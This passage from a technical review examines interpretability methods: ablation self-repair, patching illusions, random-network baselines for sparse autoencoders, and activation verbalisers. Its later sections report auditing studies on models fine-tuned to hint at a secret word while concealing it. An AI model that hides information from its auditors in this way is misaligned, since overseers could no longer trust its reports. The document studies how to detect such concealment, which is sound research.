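| Ablate it after removing the main components | Answer's score falls | Answer's score rises by less than before, or not at all |

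Gong and colleagues' results for the eight labelled backups fit neither column. In the intact model, ablating one backup lowered the margin by 0.047 on average, so the backups were already helping. When the researchers weakened the name movers by 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the average drop rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

That is almost exactly a straight line, with no sign of a switch, so Ahmad and colleagues seem right that the response is a standing property of the network. But "counterweight" is a misleading name for these heads, because they supported the answer throughout. The name better fits the late MLP layers in the Hydra study and Rushing and Nanda's cancelling neurons.

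An average over eight heads could hide a few that do switch on. Head 6 in layer 10 may be one. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers tripled its direct contribution, from 0.07 to 0.21, while Ahmad and colleagues found no clear slope for it. These results don't conflict, because the studies disturbed different sets of name movers and measured different effects. A decisive experiment would vary all three name movers in small steps and record each backup's direct and total effects at every step. Ahmad and colleagues accept that it would count against their account if a component had almost no coupling in the intact model and became active only under ablation.

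### Patches that open an unused pathway

Self-repair makes a real cause look unimportant. Activation patching can make something that isn't a cause look like one, when the patch changes the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when a researcher patches a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons' activity. Their toy network has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

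(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

Only h₃ carries the signal. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is zero on every input. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in the combination h₁ + h₂ from a run on the input 5. The patch raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

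The patch produces this result by using the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, while h₃ keeps its old value. The researcher would expect the same result if h₁ + h₂ carried the signal.

Makelov and colleagues used an automatic search to find a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to encode the order of the two names, although the layer contributed very little to the circuit. The same effect could explain why editing a layer's weights sometimes changes a fact in a language model even when the fact doesn't seem to be stored there, since a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. Their paper also describes a successful search, in which further experiments confirmed that the model used the direction.

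One test for an illusion splits the direction into a part that affects the output of the next set of weights and a part that doesn't. If patching only the first part has much less effect than patching the whole direction, that suggests an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a correct explanation. In the toy network, h₃ alone is the right answer, but the readable part of that direction raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, or 20 percent of the full effect. By my calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent, so it scores higher on the test. Wu and colleagues add that rescaling the readable part to full length, as the original code did, makes the problem worse. I find instead that rescaling restores the whole effect for both directions. The test fails to identify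 the right direction with or without rescaling, but a network with a single output is too simple to show how well the test works on a real layer.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak. Patching directions in its MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while the model normally gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues relied on how far the patch shifted the scores of the two names, and that shift can be large even if the answer stays the same.

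Both groups accept the algebra. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because the patch reveals a real fact about how the network can respond. Their objection is fair if the aim is to control a model. But explaining why the model gave a particular answer requires finding the pathway that was active at the time, and h₂ was inactive.

### Activity outside the normal range

No input to the toy network could produce the state (3, 2, 1), because h₂ is always zero and h₁ always equals h₃. Ablation can also put a model into a state that no input could produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that the model may then behave erratically, since training never required it to handle such states sensibly, and that some self-repair may be just a side effect of this erratic behavior.

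Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how far an ablation goes. If m is the midpoint between the core's values on two matched statements, Δ is the opposite statement's value minus the current one, and v is the replacement value, then

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Measured from the midpoint of 2, the signal is +1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one. Replacing the activity with zero makes the signal −2 on both. On the true statement this is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. On the false statement the dose is +2, so ablation doubles the signal it was supposed to remove.

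Using the average, 2, would give a dose of 0 on both statements, but a single average can't suit every pair. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose from mean ablation for two name mover heads, it fell outside the normal range for 8 percent of sentence pairs with one head and 40 percent with the other. Taking the value from another input instead changes almost nothing if that input belongs to the same class, and reverses the signal if it belongs to the other class.

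Ablation could have a small effect because the replacement barely changed the signal, or a large effect because the replacement put the model in a state it never enters on its own.

### What an experimenter can do

To guard against backups, a researcher can ablate components in groups, as Mueller suggests, and repeat the single ablations after removing the components already known to matter. Holding later components at their normal outputs shows what the ablated component contributed directly, and releasing them one group at a time shows which groups produce the repair. To check separately for the effect of normalisation, the researcher can fix S at its value in the intact run.

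Before the ablation, the researcher should record whether each later component helps the answer in the intact model or hinders it, as a counterweight does. The researcher should then weaken the main component gradually instead of only removing it. If a counterweight hinders the answer less as a result, the researcher should not report that it has taken over the main component's role.

A successful patch along a direction found by search needs support from a different kind of experiment. The researcher can check whether the whole component matters to the task, whether each part of the direction varies on ordinary inputs, and whether later components read it. In the toy network, the second check would have shown that h₂ does not vary. Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely for directions in the residual stream (the running sum of the components' outputs) than for directions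 inside an MLP layer.

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation because it can produce unnatural activity. Researchers should take replacement values from closely matched inputs and report how many fall outside the range seen on ordinary text. An effect that appears only with those out-of-range values is poor evidence about how the model normally works.

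## Descriptions of internal features and activations

The components in a circuit claim also need descriptions. A single neuron is often hard to describe because it responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to recover those directions, then use a language model to give each one a label such as "legal terms".

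### How a feature gets its label

An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its input. For activity x, a sparse autoencoder calculates a strength zⱼ for each feature j, then rebuilds the activity from the features' directions dⱼ:

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ.

Strengths are never negative, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises high total feature strength. Suppose the activity is (1.2, 1.6) and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features together rebuild the activity exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. The third rebuilds it alone with a strength of 2, so its penalty is smaller. Some designs drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active at once.

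An autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. A language model therefore reads passages in which each feature was active and labels it. EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source AI tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

To score a label, a language model uses it to predict when the feature fires. In detection, the model judges which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The score is the chance that the model rates a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. A high score means the label predicts the feature's activity, but the feature may still have no effect on the output.

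### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation test used on saliency maps to this procedure. They compared five versions of each Pythia model they tested, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. An embedding is the vector that represents a word, or part of one, when it enters the network.

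| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Fully re-randomised | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | Values before training | Values before training |
| Noise control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

The re-randomised weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones. The researchers trained autoencoders on several layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights wrote labels for these features and tested them.

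In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively low. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of random networks about as well as that of trained ones.

The clearest difference was in how many words each feature responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy:

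H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t in the passages that activate it most. A feature that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy is a good sign only if the label also predicts the feature's activity.

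### Why a random network has features to label

A random network gives "file" the same embedding every time, and its layers turn that embedding into a fairly consistent pattern. An autoencoder can find the pattern, and a language model can easily label it "the word *file*". In the noise control, "file" enters as a different vector each time, so the autoencoder has no consistent pattern to find.

Heap and colleagues show the simplest case algebraically. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active concepts and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

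Wx = (WD)z.

The list z is unchanged, but the concepts have new directions. Real networks contain steps that this equation leaves out, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks that included one such step. These networks preserved the sparse structure of their inputs and sometimes seemed to increase it. Even pure noise became easier to describe with a few features after passing through one of these networks. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in language models.

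The result shows that a good average score is not evidence that the features reflect anything the network learned. The labels may still be true, since "the word *file*" may be an accurate label even for a random network, which does respond to that word.

### Replies, and measures that tell the networks apart

Defenders of the method mostly accept the result but attribute it to the scoring. One commenter on the forum site GreaterWrong points out that single-word features are the easiest to label, and that all three random-network examples they saw in the paper's appendix were single-word features. The commenter also cites Anthropic's 2023 experiment on a one-layer network with random weights. That experiment also produced single-word features, but the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others.

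This reply fits the entropy results, and Heap and colleagues agree that autoencoders may capture more in trained networks. But the label score is still an unreliable measure of quality, since an autoencoder could score well by finding mostly single-word features.

Other measures do distinguish between trained and untrained networks. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, compared a trained Pythia-1B with the same model before training. The trained network scored much higher on sparse probing, which checks whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. The untrained network scored higher on a test that disturbs the features for one concept and checks that classifiers for other concepts still work. *SAEBench* warns that its tests were designed to compare autoencoders on the same network. A trained network's activity contains more information about most concepts, so its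 higher probing score may be weak evidence about the autoencoder.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the computation in part of a network by measuring how much each output feature changes when an input feature changes slightly. Far fewer of these connections mattered in trained networks than in random ones. This held both for ordinary autoencoders and for the paper's own kind, which are trained to favour fewer connections. The measure is better suited to testing whether a feature belongs to a learned computation, because structure copied from the input text does not by itself produce a simple relation between one set of features and the next.

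### Randomising the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. They asked whether the usual scores show when an autoencoder has learned little about a trained network, whereas Heap and colleagues had asked whether the scores show when the network itself has learned nothing.

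The main experiments used the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and three restricted versions of the autoencoder:

- in the frozen decoder, the features' directions stay at random values;
- in the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, though its threshold can change;
- in the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

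The table shows what share of the variation in the activity a JumpReLU autoencoder reconstructs and how a BatchTopK autoencoder scores on a causal editing test.

| Version | Reconstruction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In the editing test, a researcher copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still report that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second.

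Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but that is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, which is a weak null control because its directions can still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction orthogonal to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

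The two strictly frozen versions did clearly worse on both measures in the table. The gap in editing is larger than it looks, because an edit that changed nothing would fail on the first fact and succeed on the second, scoring about 0.5. Labels were also worse when the encoder was frozen. Only about 30 percent of those features had a label score above 0.7, while the average score was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

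Sparse probing fails most clearly. With the single best feature for each concept, the frozen decoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as the fully trained autoencoder, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. This also weakens the *SAEBench* result, because a good probing score on a trained network doesn't require well-chosen features.

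A synthetic test gave more direct evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well without finding the true features. The researchers built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 percent.

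Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Another useful check is whether two autoencoders trained from different random starts find the same features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares their agreement with that between random sets of directions. When training used too little compute, the reconstruction error could appear to have settled while agreement was still within 1.5 percent of the random level.

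### Describing activity without seeing it

Verbalisation methods use free text to describe a network's activity at a particular moment, whereas a feature label summarises many passages. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives activity from the target model and answers a question about it. Patchscopes patches the activity into a model that has had no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activity.

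*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these answers reveal anything about the target that its input text doesn't. In the usual tasks, the verbaliser has to state a fact, such as the country's currency when the target reads about the United States. As a control, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but not the activity. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact.

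| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, from activity | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from activity | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Success on this task therefore does not show that a verbaliser has read the target's knowledge, because the verbaliser could recover "United States" from the activity and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. To test this possibility, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activity, then gave that text to an ordinary Llama. This two-step method matched LIT, with an average accuracy of 0.64.

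### When the two models know different things

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of facts about fictional people. They trained the target, but not the verbaliser, on these facts. In one version, the facts matched what the people's names might suggest, and LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. When they shuffled the facts between people, accuracy fell to 3 percent. With invented names and answers, accuracy was zero for every kind of fact.

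Those failures suggest that the verbaliser was guessing from the names. But a target that has learned someone's favourite food may not represent it internally when it reads the person's name, in which case even a perfect verbaliser would fail.

The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The researchers taught the invented facts to the verbaliser and applied it to a target that had never learned them. A faithful verbaliser should have recovered none of them, but LIT scored 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, averaged over the six kinds of fact. When the target had learned the facts, the scores were 0.24 and 0.35, so whether the target had learned them made no visible difference. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, but the invented words could only have come from the verbaliser.

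### Verbalisers that find what the text leaves out

A better test uses information that the target model holds but that appears in neither the input text nor the verbaliser's training. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained verbalisers on about a million varied examples, using only activations from the original models. It then applied the verbalisers to copies of those models that had been fine-tuned to hold new information.

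On a rebuilt PersonaQA with shuffled facts, training raised the open-weight models' accuracy from about 5 percent to about 14 percent. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, although the amount and variety of training made no clear difference to its score. Another test used models that earlier researchers had trained to hint at a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. These results count as passes, but an auditor could not rely on a verbaliser that is usually wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also note that it guesses even when it has little information.

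Secret-word tests need a null control, because a verbaliser may produce some words whatever the model is hiding. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often each word appeared in descriptions of models that concealed a different one. Most words rarely appeared in these descriptions, but "book" appeared in 40 percent of those for copies of Qwen2.5-7B. A high success rate on "book" would therefore be weak evidence that the verbaliser had detected the hidden word.

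Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model describes the target model's activity, another rebuilds the activity from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. This doesn't guarantee a useful description, because repeating the text the target model was reading could also help to rebuild its activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the initial training uses summaries of that text, written by Claude.

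*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that these descriptions do more than repeat the text. The researchers took autoencoders trained on four original models and applied them unchanged to twelve fine-tuned copies. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never say it, so a description that only repeated the text would not contain the word. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, though the verbaliser may have guessed it from the hints in some cases.

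### Hidden facts are not the same as reasons

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's internal activity help an auditor. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activity than when it read the original text. The descriptions contained information that the model had but could not readily report. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so the text also contained this information.

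Their hint test is closer to asking for a reason. The researchers gave Qwen 30 exam questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. An LLM judge then tried to work out the cause from a description of Qwen's activity at the square.

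Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes that helped on most other tests did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activity may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a 2026 study in which several methods of reading activity, including theirs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A verbaliser can therefore reveal a hidden fact but fail to explain an answer.

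A description that omits a concept is also poor evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuned oracles failed to report a concept that a separate method could still detect in the activations. Different verbalisers may describe the same activations differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) compared an oracle with a natural language autoencoder and found that their answers shared only a minority of concepts.

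A simple control keeps the question and candidate answers fixed but swaps in activations from another input. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes this check for its method of ranking candidate concepts. If the ranking stays the same after the swap, it came from the question or the candidates rather than the activations.

### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats results like these as examples of a general statistical problem. It argues that an explanation is an estimate made from limited data, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against an explicit alternative, such as the same network with random weights. If a researcher applies the same method to B random networks, then

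p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least 20 random networks, since the smallest possible p with 20 is 1/21.

The researchers applied this test to classifiers that read a network's internal activity. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, classifiers on every layer of a trained BERT model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from classifiers on 100 randomised copies of the model. When predicting parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

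The choice of alternative therefore depends on the claim. To test whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the figure fell to about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained network's final layers did significantly better than that, which is evidence that the network adds geographical information to what the embeddings contain.

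One could reply that each failure is specific to one method and that better methods will fix it. The paper argues that many of the proposed fixes, including random baselines, are already statistical remedies, which researchers adopt one method at a time. The debate over sparse autoencoders gives both positions some support. Their defenders were right that single-word features explained much of the problem with label scores, but researchers needed a comparison with random networks to see how little those scores proved.

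Computing time is a more practical objection. The paper describes many of these comparisons as needing little computation, which is true of a simple classifier, but a sparse autoencoder has to be retrained for each random network. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours per autoencoder, so training twenty for a single layer would take one graphics processor ten days. Researchers could use smaller autoencoders for the comparison, as long as they also used a smaller one for the trained network.

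The paper also accepts that beating random networks is a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may pass it. In the invented network where A and B could each supply "Mary", a researcher who kept only A working would conclude that A produces the answer, and one who kept only B working would conclude that B does. Both explanations would beat a random network, and more examples of the same kind would not decide between them. The paper recommends asking questions that would distinguish the explanations, such as what happens when each component fails alone and when both fail together. If more than one explanation still fits the evidence, it recommends reporting them all.
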